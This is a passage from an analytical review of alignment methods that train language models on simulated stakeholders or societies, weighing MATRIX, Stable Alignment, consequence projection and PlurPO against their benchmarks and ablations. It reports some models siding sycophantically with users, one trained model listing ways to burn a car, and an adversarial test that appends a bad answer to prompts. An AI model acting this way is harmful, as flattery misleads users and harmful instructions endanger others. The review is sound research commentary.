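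Suppose six of 12 critiques each work 90 per cent of the time, the other six each work 20 per cent of the time, and all 12 together work 95 per cent of the time. Then $\lambda$ is at least 0.85, and the theorem applies only if the fixed critique never works more than about 6 per cent of the time.

The proof also assumes that the number of interactions grows without limit and that they are independent draws, but the experiments used at most 12, and each action in a scene responds to earlier ones. Finally, the fixed critique is a weaker baseline than the real Constitutional AI, in which each answer gets its own critique. The theorem gives little reason to prefer MATRIX, so the case for it has to rest on experiments.

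### Projecting consequences across a society

A scene with four characters can't show much of how advice would affect a country. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of Medicare Part D, an American programme that was meant to make drugs affordable for older people but unexpectedly created barriers for people on low incomes. To find such harms, they project chains of events and then ask how each would affect particular groups.

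A request modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal illustrates the method. A user who leads a team of car engineers wants software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine to pass it. The base model's first answer explains how to design the software. Another model, the projector, then lists events that this advice could cause, followed by events that those could cause, one level at a time. In this example, it predicts that the authorities would investigate the software and a public outcry would follow.

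The projector labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth, or when every new event is unlikely. The program keeps the events that rank highest for likelihood and severity, and the model names the population groups each would affect. For the most important groups, the projector describes their likely concerns and experiences. The base model receives all this with a summary of the main events and rewrites its answer. In the emissions case, the new answer strongly advised against manipulating the tests.

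Sun and colleagues left out names and dates so that the model couldn't recall the scandal. But the request describes the affair so closely that a model trained on later news could probably recognise it anyway. The case shows that the feedback can change an answer, but it's weak evidence that the projector can predict something new.

Sun and colleagues say the projector doesn't need to be aligned, since it only predicts events and doesn't judge whether an answer is safe. If so, the design would have the advantage of adding information about consequences without adding a judge's values. However, the projector in their experiments was gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI had already trained for safety. Rating severity also requires value judgements, since ranking a factory closure against the pollution of a river means deciding how much jobs and rivers matter.

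For the tests, gpt-4o compared pairs of answers to 100 requests from each of three safety benchmarks. The table compares the projection with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss an answer. These results come from running the projection at answer time, before any training.

| Benchmark | Win / tie / loss, 13B Wizard-Vicuna answers and gpt-4o-mini projects | Win / tie / loss, gpt-4o-mini does both |
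|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92 / 6 / 2 per cent | 99 / 1 / 0 per cent |
| SafeRLHF | 76 / 10 / 14 per cent | 61 / 21 / 18 per cent |
| WildGuardMix | 54 / 21 / 25 per cent | 50 / 11 / 39 per cent |

The last column is more informative because the answering model gets no help from a stronger model there. The method does best on AdvBench, which consists mostly of short, blunt requests for harmful content. The harm in those requests is clear without projecting events over several years. The method does worst on WildGuardMix, where some requests hide their purpose in a long story. Sun and colleagues say that such stories interfere with the projection.

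They also built a set of 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to harm later, which is closer to the method's purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests and people checked them. The projection improved the model's ability to identify the harmful ones by more than 20 per cent. But the annotators labelled the requests after reading chains of consequences that a language model had drafted, and this may favour a method that produces similar chains.

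Sun and colleagues then trained the Wizard-Vicuna models with DPO to favour the refined answers, using 12,000 requests from HH-RLHF. The trained models still won more often than they lost, but by a smaller margin. On AdvBench, 61 per cent of the comparisons with a model trained on self-refined answers were ties, so the new method won at most 39 per cent.

Foreseeing a harm doesn't guarantee a better answer. One user planned to hold up a convenience store and asked how long to make his cousin wait in the car. The feedback was reasonable and named residents and the police among those affected. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but still advised him to keep the cousin waiting as briefly as possible.

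The projections contain mistakes. Of the errors analysed, 71.6 per cent were causal, meaning that one event didn't plausibly lead to the next. That figure doesn't measure how often the projector gets an event wrong. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't properly model the uncertainty of the chains. The likelihood labels are crude, and a long chain of fairly likely events can be very unlikely as a whole. For example, five steps that each have a 70 per cent chance have about a 17 per cent chance of all happening.

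*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertainty more carefully, though over much shorter horizons. It trains a small model to predict several possible reactions to an action, with a probability for each. In its example, a buyer has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a price of \$90 and a 90 per cent chance of accepting \$80. The expected revenue is \$54 for the higher price and \$72 for the lower. A seller who looked only at the most likely reaction would expect a sale either way and ask for \$90.

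Pham and colleagues estimated the probabilities by repeating each action 50 times from the same point in a simulated conversation and counting the replies. Keeping several possible futures and their probabilities improved results in all five test environments. However, the forecasts mainly help the acting agent reach its own goals. The probabilities also describe how language models reply when they play buyers, and real buyers may behave differently.

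Work on models that also read images takes a similar approach. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) adds the physical or social consequence of a finished answer to the formal description of what training should account for.

### A veto for each person affected

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce social sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users they're in the right much more often than other people would. They think this happens partly because training concentrates on the user and neglects everyone else. Their method, PlurPO, lets the perspectives of those other people influence which answers training favours.

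In one example, a busy researcher asks whether it's all right to have an AI write their conference reviews. A frozen copy of the model proposes ten stakeholders and keeps three: the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the researcher's partner. The model in training then produces ten candidate answers. Because it tends to side with the user, some candidates come from prompting it to answer as one of the stakeholders, or from retelling the request from another person's point of view.

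The frozen copy then classifies each candidate answer as endorsing the user's action or pushing back. It also plays the three stakeholders and the user, each of whom accepts or vetoes the answer. An answer about the need for self-care might satisfy the researcher but not the authors or the area chair, while one about what the researcher owes to colleagues might satisfy everybody. PlurPO pairs answers that everyone accepts with answers that somebody vetoes, and trains the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

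PlurPO reduced how often four models endorsed users who stated an intention to cause harm, from an average of 34.4 per cent to 3.4 per cent. On general requests for advice, the goal was to endorse users as often as human advisers do, and the average gap between the models and the humans fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 34.1 per cent of the time, down from 75.0 per cent. But after PlurPO, the models also blamed more of the posters whom the forum had cleared.

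To compare simulated reactions with ordinary preference training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on preferences they inferred from human answers to the same requests for advice. That model endorsed users in 89.4 per cent of the answers that took a clear side, up from 82.6 per cent before training. With PlurPO, the figure was 48.9 per cent, against a target of about 51 per cent.

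The simulated vetoes may not fully explain this striking difference. The comparison model's training pairs came only from its own ordinary answers, with the human answer to each request used only to decide which to prefer, while PlurPO's pool deliberately included answers from other points of view. The comparison model also learned to rank its training pairs perfectly, which suggests overfitting. PlurPO also used some human data, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tuned its prompts and settings to match the human endorsement rate on a separate set of requests.

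They also tried stronger models as the simulator. Results varied, but some models, including GPT-5.5, did about as well as the frozen copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, so PlurPO apparently doesn't need a stronger simulator. This fits Pang and colleagues' idea that a simulation mostly draws out what a model already has.

As a side effect of the training, the model sometimes answered as one of the stakeholders and told the user it felt hurt. This happened in 26.7 per cent of answers to statements of harmful intent, and an extra round of training reduced it to 4.9 per cent.

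### Who gets imagined and whose objection counts

All these methods have to choose which people to simulate, and that choice can determine the answer in advance. MATRIX's prompt asks for frontline workers, managers, staff of key government departments and ordinary civilians, and its limit of four roles leaves room for about one of each. The list suits a question about closing a hospital, but it is much less suited to a note about a barking dog, because including a manager and an official would leave fewer roles for people such as the dog's owner and a child who can't sleep. Even in the bank example, none of the roles is a customer, although the critiques mention customers.

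Sun and colleagues' projector works with population groups, so it is more likely to identify low-income patients than one particular cashier. By contrast, PlurPO's stakeholders are mostly people the user might know, and it keeps only three of them. In the conference review example, cutting the list to three removed the researcher's adviser but kept the researcher's partner. PlurPO could easily omit readers who would later rely on badly reviewed papers.

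None of these procedures includes a step for identifying people who were left out. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching ethics to groups of students, comes closer. When a student proposes a stakeholder in a product, the model must classify that stakeholder as direct, indirect or excluded. The tool also shows students material such as a review by a passer-by, which might help them see that face detection could invade the privacy of people who never chose to use the product. A simulator could use the same labels to look for people it had overlooked, though it would find only those the model could identify.

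Naming the right group doesn't guarantee that the model will raise that group's concerns, either. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, giving models a stakeholder group's persona changed their stance but didn't lead them to reproduce the claims that the group had actually made. A simulated trade unionist may therefore oppose a rule without mentioning the night-shift danger that real members described. This is a serious weakness because a main reason to consult people is that they know things the adviser doesn't.

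MATRIX has no explicit rule for handling disagreements between stakeholders. The modulator condenses everything into one summary, which the model uses to revise its answer. If the dog's owner wants to be left alone and the child's parents want the barking to stop, the summary may mention both, but the procedure doesn't specify how much weight to give either. Sun and colleagues' ranking does set priorities, but it can drop a group whose suffering is unlikely, even if it would be severe.

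Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose a veto because adding up preferences could let a majority override one badly affected person. But a veto also lets people block answers when their objections deserve no weight. Suppose a user wants to leave a violent partner and asks whether that's the right decision. If the model simulates the partner accurately, he vetoes any answer that supports her. If she vetoes the answers that push back, no answer is acceptable to everyone, and PlurPO gets no training pair from the request. If the model simulates her as willing to accept criticism, training will favour an answer that tells her to reconsider.

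The model could avoid this problem by playing the partner as a reasonable man who accepts that she should go. It may well do so, since models trained to be helpful tend to write reasonable characters. The answer would then be right because the model already had a view about which objections were legitimate and wrote the character to match.

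## Benchmark comparisons with other training methods

In 2024, Liu et al. and Pang et al. both reported that their methods beat several forms of preference training. Newer systems have long since overtaken every model they tested, so the scores matter mainly for what they show about the methods. That depends on what data the competing methods were trained on, and neither paper trained them on human preferences.

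### Stable Alignment on LLaMA 7B

Liu and colleagues tested their model on 200 questions from the Anthropic dataset that supplied the topics for SANDBOX, after making sure none had come up in the simulation. People rated the answers from 1 (extremely misaligned) to 10 (extremely aligned). For an adversarial version, the researchers added a bad answer to the end of each question.

For four other benchmarks, the researchers compute which of the available answers the model favours, without having it write anything, and count how often that answer is correct. Moral Stories contrasts moral actions with immoral ones, MIC covers chatbot replies that follow or break moral rules of thumb, the chosen part of ETHICS covers duties, and TruthfulQA contrasts true answers with misinformation.

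| Model | Alignment (1–10) | Adversarial alignment (1–10) | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Reward-model training | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Chain-of-Hindsight | 6.13 | 5.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
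| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward-model row is for TRLX, an open-source version of RLHF. Chain-of-Hindsight expresses the judgment of each answer in words and trains the model on that text. RRHF trains a model to rank several answers in the same order as their ratings.

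Stable Alignment beat every other method trained on LLaMA, and its lead of 0.81 over DPO on the ordinary questions is probably not due to chance. Liu and colleagues print a second number beside each score, 1.6 for both of these methods, without explaining it. If it is the standard deviation of the ratings, the lead is about five times its standard error with 200 questions. Stable Alignment's lead over RRHF on ETHICS is only two percentage points, which could easily be noise.

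Before fine-tuning, Alpaca scored below 0.5 on the multiple-choice benchmarks Moral Stories, MIC and ETHICS. That is worse than guessing if each item offers one good and one bad option, as the paper's description suggests. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fixing whatever made the model favour the wrong option, which needn't be its values.

Human annotators compared the models in pairs, with 1,000 annotations per pair, and preferred Stable Alignment to every baseline more than half the time. They considered it at least as good as ChatGPT in 66 per cent of comparisons on ordinary questions and 69 per cent on adversarial ones. Those figures include ties, so they are consistent with ChatGPT's higher average scores.

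Liu and colleagues also asked 206 people in the United States to rate four models on a seven-point scale. For harmlessness, Stable Alignment averaged 5.52 and ChatGPT 5.69, both well above the 4.25 for the model given only supervised fine-tuning. RRHF improved on harmlessness but did worse in other respects. Stable Alignment and ChatGPT differed significantly only in engagement, where Stable Alignment averaged 4.68 and ChatGPT 4.15.

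This is a respectable result for a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the agents in SANDBOX had revised their answers partly to be more engaging, so the training aimed directly at engagement. The study also left out DPO and reward-model training, so it doesn't show whether participants would have noticed a difference from ordinary preference training.

### Every baseline learned from the simulation

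The trained baselines all used data from SANDBOX. Supervised fine-tuning copied the simulated society's good answers, and the preference methods learned from its comparisons and ratings. The table therefore shows how well each method uses simulated data, and Stable Alignment clearly does best. It doesn't show whether simulated data is better or worse than human preference data.

Liu and colleagues could fairly easily have trained one copy of Alpaca with DPO on human choices and another on choices from SANDBOX, then compared the two. Their questions came from a dataset in which people had already chosen between two answers to each request. Pang and colleagues took their training requests from the same dataset, but their trained baselines don't include a model trained on the human choices either.

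The comparison isn't quite fair, even as a test of how well each method uses the same data, because Stable Alignment trains on the agents' written feedback, whereas DPO and RRHF can use only the answers and their order. The written feedback could fairly count as an advantage of simulation, since ordinary preference datasets have none. But people can write comments too, so the natural comparison would be with a human dataset that includes them.

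The reward-model baseline also looks weak. It scored 5.69 on the ordinary questions, below the 6.31 of plain supervised fine-tuning, although developers normally add a reward model to improve on supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to reward the wrong thing, or that training with one is hard to keep stable. Both are real problems with RLHF, but the low score may also reflect one open-source implementation from 2023. It is therefore weak evidence that learning from a simulated society beats RLHF as a large company practises it.

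Results on other base models give a better idea of the data's effect. Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 7B and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, Bison and Unicorn.

| Base model | Alignment before | Alignment after Stable Alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 | 7.35 | 3.01 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4.59 | 7.42 | 2.83 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 6.21 | 7.49 | 1.28 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 7.33 | 7.55 | 0.22 |

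The LLaMA rows include the instruction training that turns LLaMA into Alpaca. The models started up to three points apart and finished within 0.2 points of each other, a little below ChatGPT's 7.72. Imitation would produce this pattern. OpenAI models wrote the answers and ChatGPT rated them, so a weak model trained on this data can move a long way towards their level, while a model already near that level has little left to learn. Raters may also find it hard to tell good answers apart near the top of the scale. Either way, the large gain on LLaMA 7B is a poor guide to how much the method would improve a current model.

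The training didn't noticeably harm general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Alpaca's score went from 33.7 to 34.2 per cent. This change is well within the uncertainty of 1.3 or 1.4 points that Liu and colleagues appear to give for each score, though they call it a moderate improvement.

### The adversarial test and the realignment stage

Stable Alignment's biggest lead is on the adversarial questions, where it scored 8.23, compared with 6.24 for RRHF, 5.83 for DPO and 5.22 for reward-model training. These questions have the same format as the data in its realignment stage, which trains the model to respond well after a bad answer in the prompt. The other methods had no such stage. When Liu and colleagues left out realignment, Stable Alignment scored 6.59 and its lead over RRHF fell from 1.99 points to 0.35, so about four-fifths of the lead came from practising the kind of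 prompt used in the test.

That practice is still useful if attackers use such prompts, but it may not help against a disguised harmful request. The paper's appendix includes one such request, in which the user wants to take money from a bank unnoticed to help the poor. The trained model gave a good answer, refusing and suggesting volunteering, but a single example can't show how it would handle a range of attacks.

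Adding the bad answer to the prompt is meant to make a model behave worse, but Stable Alignment scored higher with it than without it, and so did ChatGPT, which rose from 7.72 to 8.43. This is probably because the bad answer makes the harmful purpose of a request obvious, which helps any model that has already learned to refuse. The attack did work on the weaker baselines, and Alpaca's score more than halved. The test may therefore exaggerate the difference between models that refuse reliably and models that don't.

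### MATRIX against AI preference training

Pang and colleagues compared their 30-billion-parameter model with several methods that also need no human labels. Two of these, RLAIF and RLCD, are similar to ordinary preference training, and the team trained both with DPO instead of a separate reward model. Their version of RLAIF uses the AI feedback from Constitutional AI. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) prompts a model to answer in a harmless way and then in a harmful way, and treats the answer from the harmless prompt as the preferred one.

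GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 100 requests drawn at random from each of four datasets. The figures are the percentages of requests on which the MATRIX-tuned model won, tied and lost.

| Opponent | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Alignment (rebuilt) | 80 / 16 / 4 | 80 / 13 / 7 | 78 / 9 / 13 | 73 / 14 / 13 |
| RLAIF | 84 / 6 / 10 | 80 / 5 / 15 | 71 / 19 / 10 | 72 / 18 / 10 |
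| RLCD | 66 / 13 / 21 | 62 / 20 / 18 | 44 / 15 / 41 | 50 / 17 / 33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, for reference | 65 / 9 / 26 | 64 / 6 / 30 | 74 / 5 / 21 | 58 / 9 / 33 |

The version of Stable Alignment that lost decisively in the first row lacked most of what defines the method. Pang and colleagues say the training code wasn't available, so they ran a society of 100 agents for 500 rounds, collected the feedback and ratings from their own unaligned base model, and used supervised fine-tuning on the top-rated answers. This left out the strong OpenAI teachers, the contrastive loss and the realignment stage. The trained model's answer to the question about burning a car described this as a serious crime and then listed ways to do it.

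The rebuilt version allows a different comparison, between having the same uncensored model rate answers as a member of a society and having it play out their consequences in a scene. Supervised fine-tuning followed in both cases, and the scenes worked much better. This may be because an uncensored model is a poor rater of harmful answers, whereas a scene makes it describe the harm before it revises an answer.

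RLAIF may also have suffered from the weak base model. Bai and colleagues started with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful, which could presumably criticise an answer or choose the less harmful of two when instructed. The uncensored model had not had this training. It got worse at ordinary conversation after RLAIF, which suggests that the RLAIF training went badly.

RLCD is the stronger baseline, and MATRIX's results against it are mixed. MATRIX won clearly on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On AdvBench it won 44 per cent and lost 41, which is effectively a draw because the standard error of that difference is about nine points with 100 requests. On HarmfulQA its lead of 17 points is about twice the standard error. With smaller, 13-billion-parameter models the AdvBench result was 61 / 14 / 25, so the near tie may be partly due to chance, or RLCD may benefit more from a larger model.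 RLCD evidently achieves much of the same improvement by only contrasting two prompts, without characters or scenes.

The instructions given to GPT-4 also favoured the kind of answer that MATRIX produces. GPT-4 gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Pang and colleagues repeated each comparison with the answers in reverse order and averaged the results, to cancel any preference for a position. This does not correct for a preference for length and detail, so a short refusal can lose even if it is completely harmless.

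Pang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge harmlessness alone on HH-RLHF. MATRIX's win/tie/loss percentages changed from 66/13/21 to 46/38/16 against RLCD, and from 84/6/10 to 72/18/10 against RLAIF. MATRIX still came out ahead of both, but many of its wins over RLCD became ties. If GPT-4 is right, MATRIX's answers in those cases were better in some other way but no safer.

According to the paper's conclusion, the 13-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-3.5-Turbo on all four benchmarks, but this is overstated. The appendix lists 47 per cent wins and 47 per cent losses on HarmfulQA. On HH-RLHF the model won 51 per cent and lost 42 per cent, a difference too small to be conclusive with 100 requests. The 30-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is much more convincing.

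Pang and colleagues also compared MATRIX with a form of outside supervision that needs no training, in which the base model wrote 16 answers to each request and a public reward model picked one. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model with live MATRIX scenes beat this method on 75 to 84 per cent of requests, depending on the dataset. But a reward model can only pick from the answers it gets, and 16 answers from an uncensored model may all be bad. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the model for both methods, MATRIX won on only 48 to 58 per cent of requests and lost on 10 to 32 per cent.

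### General ability after training

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, so Pang and colleagues also tested general conversational ability on Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench, both scored out of ten.

| 30-billion-parameter model | Vicuna-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.37 | 6.99 |
| MATRIX | 8.49 | 6.99 |
| RLCD | 8.47 | 6.95 |
| Stable Alignment (rebuilt) | 8.40 | 6.78 |
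| RLAIF | 7.41 | 6.60 |
| Critique and revision, harmful requests only | 6.31 | 5.46 |
| Critique and revision, harmful and helpful requests | 8.14 | 6.92 |

MATRIX preserved the model's general ability, but RLCD did almost as well. The last two rows show that the choice of training requests matters a lot. Critique and revision, the supervised half of Constitutional AI, did badly when the model trained only on harmful requests, but adding helpful requests recovered most of the loss. MATRIX's training data had equal numbers of both, so its good score here may be largely due to that mixture.

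A 7-billion-parameter version of the model chose the unbiased answer more often on a social bias benchmark after training with MATRIX. Its accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.46 on questions about gender, from 0.34 to 0.48 on age and from 0.44 to 0.50 on race. Pang and colleagues report no figures for other training methods on this test, so they might have produced similar gains.

### The claim to beat GPT-4

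The MATRIX paper claims, based on 875 human ratings, that a tuned model with 13 billion parameters exceeds GPT-4 "in aligning with human values". Pang and colleagues drew 100 harmful questions in 14 categories from PKU-SafeRLHF and recruited 35 volunteers, who each compared the two models' answers to 25 of them. At least eight people judged each question. A separate set of 875 ratings covered the 30-billion-parameter model, and in both sets the volunteers preferred the MATRIX-tuned model overall.

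The volunteers first read a scoring principle and OpenAI's usage policy to learn what a harmless answer looks like. They then picked the better of two answers or declared a tie, without knowing which model wrote each. This is a sensible way to compare how two models handle harmful questions. But the 875 ratings cover only 100 questions, so they carry less information than ratings of 875 different questions would, and all the questions come from one dataset.

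The comparison also depends a lot on which style of refusal people prefer. A volunteer could easily prefer the MATRIX-tuned model's long answer about the burning car to GPT-4's one-sentence refusal, even if they thought the refusal was just as harmless. The ratings support the claim that people preferred how the tuned model answered harmful questions of this kind. They don't show that it had better values than GPT-4 in general, and they don't cover advice on a family quarrel or a medical decision.

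### Replications and later comparisons

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of either main result, and no experiment on current models that compares simulated with human feedback at equal data and compute. The search was far from exhaustive, so such work may well exist. In 2024, Cao and colleagues wrote that more research was urgently needed on how to use feedback from an environment effectively, a category in which they included simulated social interaction.

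The MATRIX paper's rebuilt version of Stable Alignment is the closest to a replication, but it leaves out too much to count as one. Liu and colleagues say they supplied data, code and launching scripts with their paper, but Pang and colleagues say the training code was unavailable. Whatever the reason, outside researchers who wanted to run the original method apparently couldn't.

The later experiment closest to a direct comparison is by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who tested simulated vetoes against preferences inferred from human answers. However, the two versions of their model learned from different pools of candidate answers.

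*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having people judge the simulated agents. Its interface, SIMPREF, lets them judge individual steps in an agent's behaviour instead of a whole episode. Training openly available models on these judgements made the agents better at coordinating events and fulfilling their roles, including at events that weren't in the training data. The paper doesn't compare human judges with simulated ones, but researchers could use its dataset to do so by having simulated judges rate the same steps.

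A fair test would start with one base model, one set of requests and one pool of candidate answers. People would choose between the answers to create one dataset, a single model would do the same for a second, and a simulated society for a third. The researchers would then train a copy of the base model on each dataset with the same algorithm, and ask people who had supplied none of the training data to judge the results. If the society's written feedback is supposed to be its main advantage, the people and the single model choosing between answers should write comments too.

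Matching the methods on compute is harder. In SANDBOX, eight peers each rate a draft for alignment and engagement, which produces 16 ratings before the agent revises anything or an observer scores it. A single model can choose between two answers in one step, so with the same compute it could label many more pairs than the simulated society. A fair test would have to allow the single model to label those extra pairs.

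## Ablations that isolate what the simulated interaction adds

A small model trained on a simulated society's answers may improve because the agents discussed those answers, or simply because a much stronger model wrote them. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much worse the method does without it. They removed the discussion by generating the training data with a single agent.

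### One agent in place of the society

The test used human alignment ratings and RealToxicPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw toxic text from a model, with higher scores being better on both. The starting models were the two versions of LLaMA after Alpaca's instruction training.

| Model and test | Before | One agent | Society | Share of the gain with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, alignment | 5.49 | 7.22 | 7.35 | 93 per cent |
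| LLaMA-2, alignment | 5.73 | 7.26 | 7.42 | 91 per cent |
| LLaMA, toxicity | 10.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 29 per cent |
| LLaMA-2, toxicity | 10.9 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 39 per cent |

On alignment, one agent produced nearly the whole gain. On toxicity, it produced about a third.

How much weight these differences can bear depends on the unexplained second number beside each score. For LLaMA's alignment it is 1.6 with the society and 1.3 with one agent. If these are standard deviations of the ratings on 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is

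$$\sqrt{\frac{1.6^2+1.3^2}{200}}\approx 0.15$$

The society's lead of 0.13 could easily be chance. By the same calculation, one agent may have preserved anywhere from 78 per cent to all of the gain. The lead is similar with LLaMA-2, at 0.16, but if both models trained on the same simulated data, the second result isn't an independent test of the society.

The toxicity leads are 2.2 and 2.0 points, with spreads of about 1. These spreads may be standard errors of the average, as they seem to be for the MMLU exam in the same table, where right-or-wrong answers would have a standard deviation of about 47 points but the reported spread is about 1.3. In that case, each toxicity lead is about one and a half times its standard error, which is only suggestive. If the spreads are instead standard deviations over hundreds of prompts, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the leads.

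The test that gives the best evidence for the society is also hard to interpret, because the units of its score are unclear. Liu and colleagues call the scorer PerplexityAPI and link to a service for running language models. They may have meant Perspective API, a toxicity classifier with a similar name, but it gives higher scores to more toxic text.

### What the single agent lacked

Liu and colleagues say the drop occurs because a lone agent has no opportunity to improve during the simulation, so the trained model can learn only from the agent's initial alignment. On this account, the agent needed criticism and a second attempt, but it isn't obvious that the criticism had to come from another agent.

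SANDBOX's peers barely differ from the agent they criticise. All the agents in a society run on the same model, and the feedback prompts that Liu and colleagues print include the question and the draft, but not the peer's own number or past answers. Agents 38 and 47 therefore receive identical prompts, and their comments differ only because text generation is partly random. Sending the same prompt eight times to agent 37, which wrote the draft, would have produced the same range of comments.

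The ablation may have removed more than the peers. Liu and colleagues don't name the model that played the single agent or say how many samples it produced. If the full dataset drew on all three societies, using one agent also reduced the variety of teacher models. Two of the three training datasets contain feedback, so a lone agent would have had to criticise itself, or those datasets would have been thin. A thin realignment dataset might explain the weak toxicity result, since realignment trains a model not to continue bad text, but that is a guess.

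In another comparison, Liu and colleagues kept many agents but removed their memories. They call this ordinary distillation, meaning that the small model just copies its teachers. They report that LLaMA learned faster and ended up better aligned when trained on data from agents with memories, which is some evidence that the accumulated history matters. However, the scores came from the TRLX baseline's reward model, which may not be reliable. People rated the model trained with that reward model below plain supervised fine-tuning on ordinary questions, though well above it on adversarial ones.

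### Agents without reward-model training

To test how much the society's values depended on the agents' earlier training, Liu and colleagues ran the simulation using only agents that OpenAI had not trained against a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. LLaMA's alignment score was 7.31 with these agents and 7.35 with the usual ones. On adversarial questions, the scores were 8.22 and 8.21, and LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern.

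So the agents didn't need prior training with a reward model. But text-davinci-002 had still learned what people like, because its training data included model answers that people had scored highly. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays OpenAI's statement that only model answers labellers rated 7 out of 7 were included.

The observer also seems to have stayed the same, since Liu and colleagues report no change for the ablation. If so, gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, would still have rated the answers from a society of text-davinci-002 agents.

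The near-identical scores therefore can't show that the society developed values of its own. Testing that would require agents and observers that had only been pretrained, and a rating prompt with no list of criteria. Liu and colleagues did run societies of models without alignment training to compare their ratings, so they could have done part of this test. Such a society would probably not teach LLaMA as well as the original did, but the result would reveal a lot about where the values come from.

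### Removing the training stages

Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMA on only the first stage of Stable Alignment, and on only the first two.

| Stages | Alignment | Adversarial alignment | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.30 |
| Imitation | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.40 |
| Imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.47 |
| All three | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.53 |

With imitation alone, the method does slightly worse than DPO on ordinary questions and about as well as RRHF, which scored 6.40 and 6.24 on the first two tests. All three methods are then learning from much the same data, answers with ratings or rankings. The method clearly outperforms preference training only when the model also trains on written feedback and on prompts that contain a bad answer.

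Learning to write feedback adds 0.13 on ordinary questions, which is within the noise, and 0.32 on adversarial ones. Realignment adds 0.79 on ordinary questions and 1.64 on adversarial ones. On ordinary questions, leaving out realignment lowered the score about six times as much as replacing the society with one agent. The format of the training data apparently mattered more than the number of agents that produced it. A single model can write a bad answer, a criticism and a better answer, and a developer could turn them into preference pairs for DPO.

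These figures don't isolate the effect of each training stage, because removing a stage also reduces the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues removed stages only from the end, so no result shows realignment without self-critic training. They also don't report the single-agent model's score on the adversarial questions, where the simulated society had the most room to improve performance.

### Roles, critiques and simulator size in MATRIX

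In MATRIX, one model plays every role, so there is no separate teacher to copy unless the researchers add one. Pang and colleagues varied the number of roles and the number of interactions, and results improved with both. The win rate rose from barely above 50 per cent with a critique from one interaction to above 70 per cent with critiques from more than four.

Pang and colleagues attribute the benefit of more roles and interactions to the wider range of viewpoints, but adding them also takes more computation. For each action, the model may have to write the action, check that it is feasible, update objects, write a critique and determine who notices it. Twelve interactions can therefore take about 60 model calls, not counting the set-up, summary and final answer.

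The competing methods used much less compute. Critique and revision ran for four rounds, debate used three agents for three rounds, and best-of-N sampling chose among 16 answers. In the timing test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an answer with a scene took about 99 times as long as a plain one, so the 16-answer baseline used roughly a sixth as much time.

RAIN, a method in which a model evaluates its own text as it writes and backtracks when it finds a problem, took about eight times as long as MATRIX in the same test. Yet the 30-billion-parameter model with MATRIX beat RAIN on 33 of 40 requests and lost on five. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the quality of an answer depends on how a method uses computation as well as how much it uses.

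The simulator's size is another clue to what the interaction adds. Pang and colleagues used one Wizard-Vicuna model to write the first answer and another to run the scene, then had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 100 requests. The figures are percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| First answer by | 7B simulator | 13B simulator | 30B simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 41 / 52 / 7 | 46 / 42 / 12 | 61 / 31 / 8 |
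| 13B model | 50 / 42 / 8 | 43 / 38 / 19 | 64 / 26 / 10 |
| 30B model | 47 / 44 / 9 | 46 / 40 / 14 | 66 / 28 / 6 |

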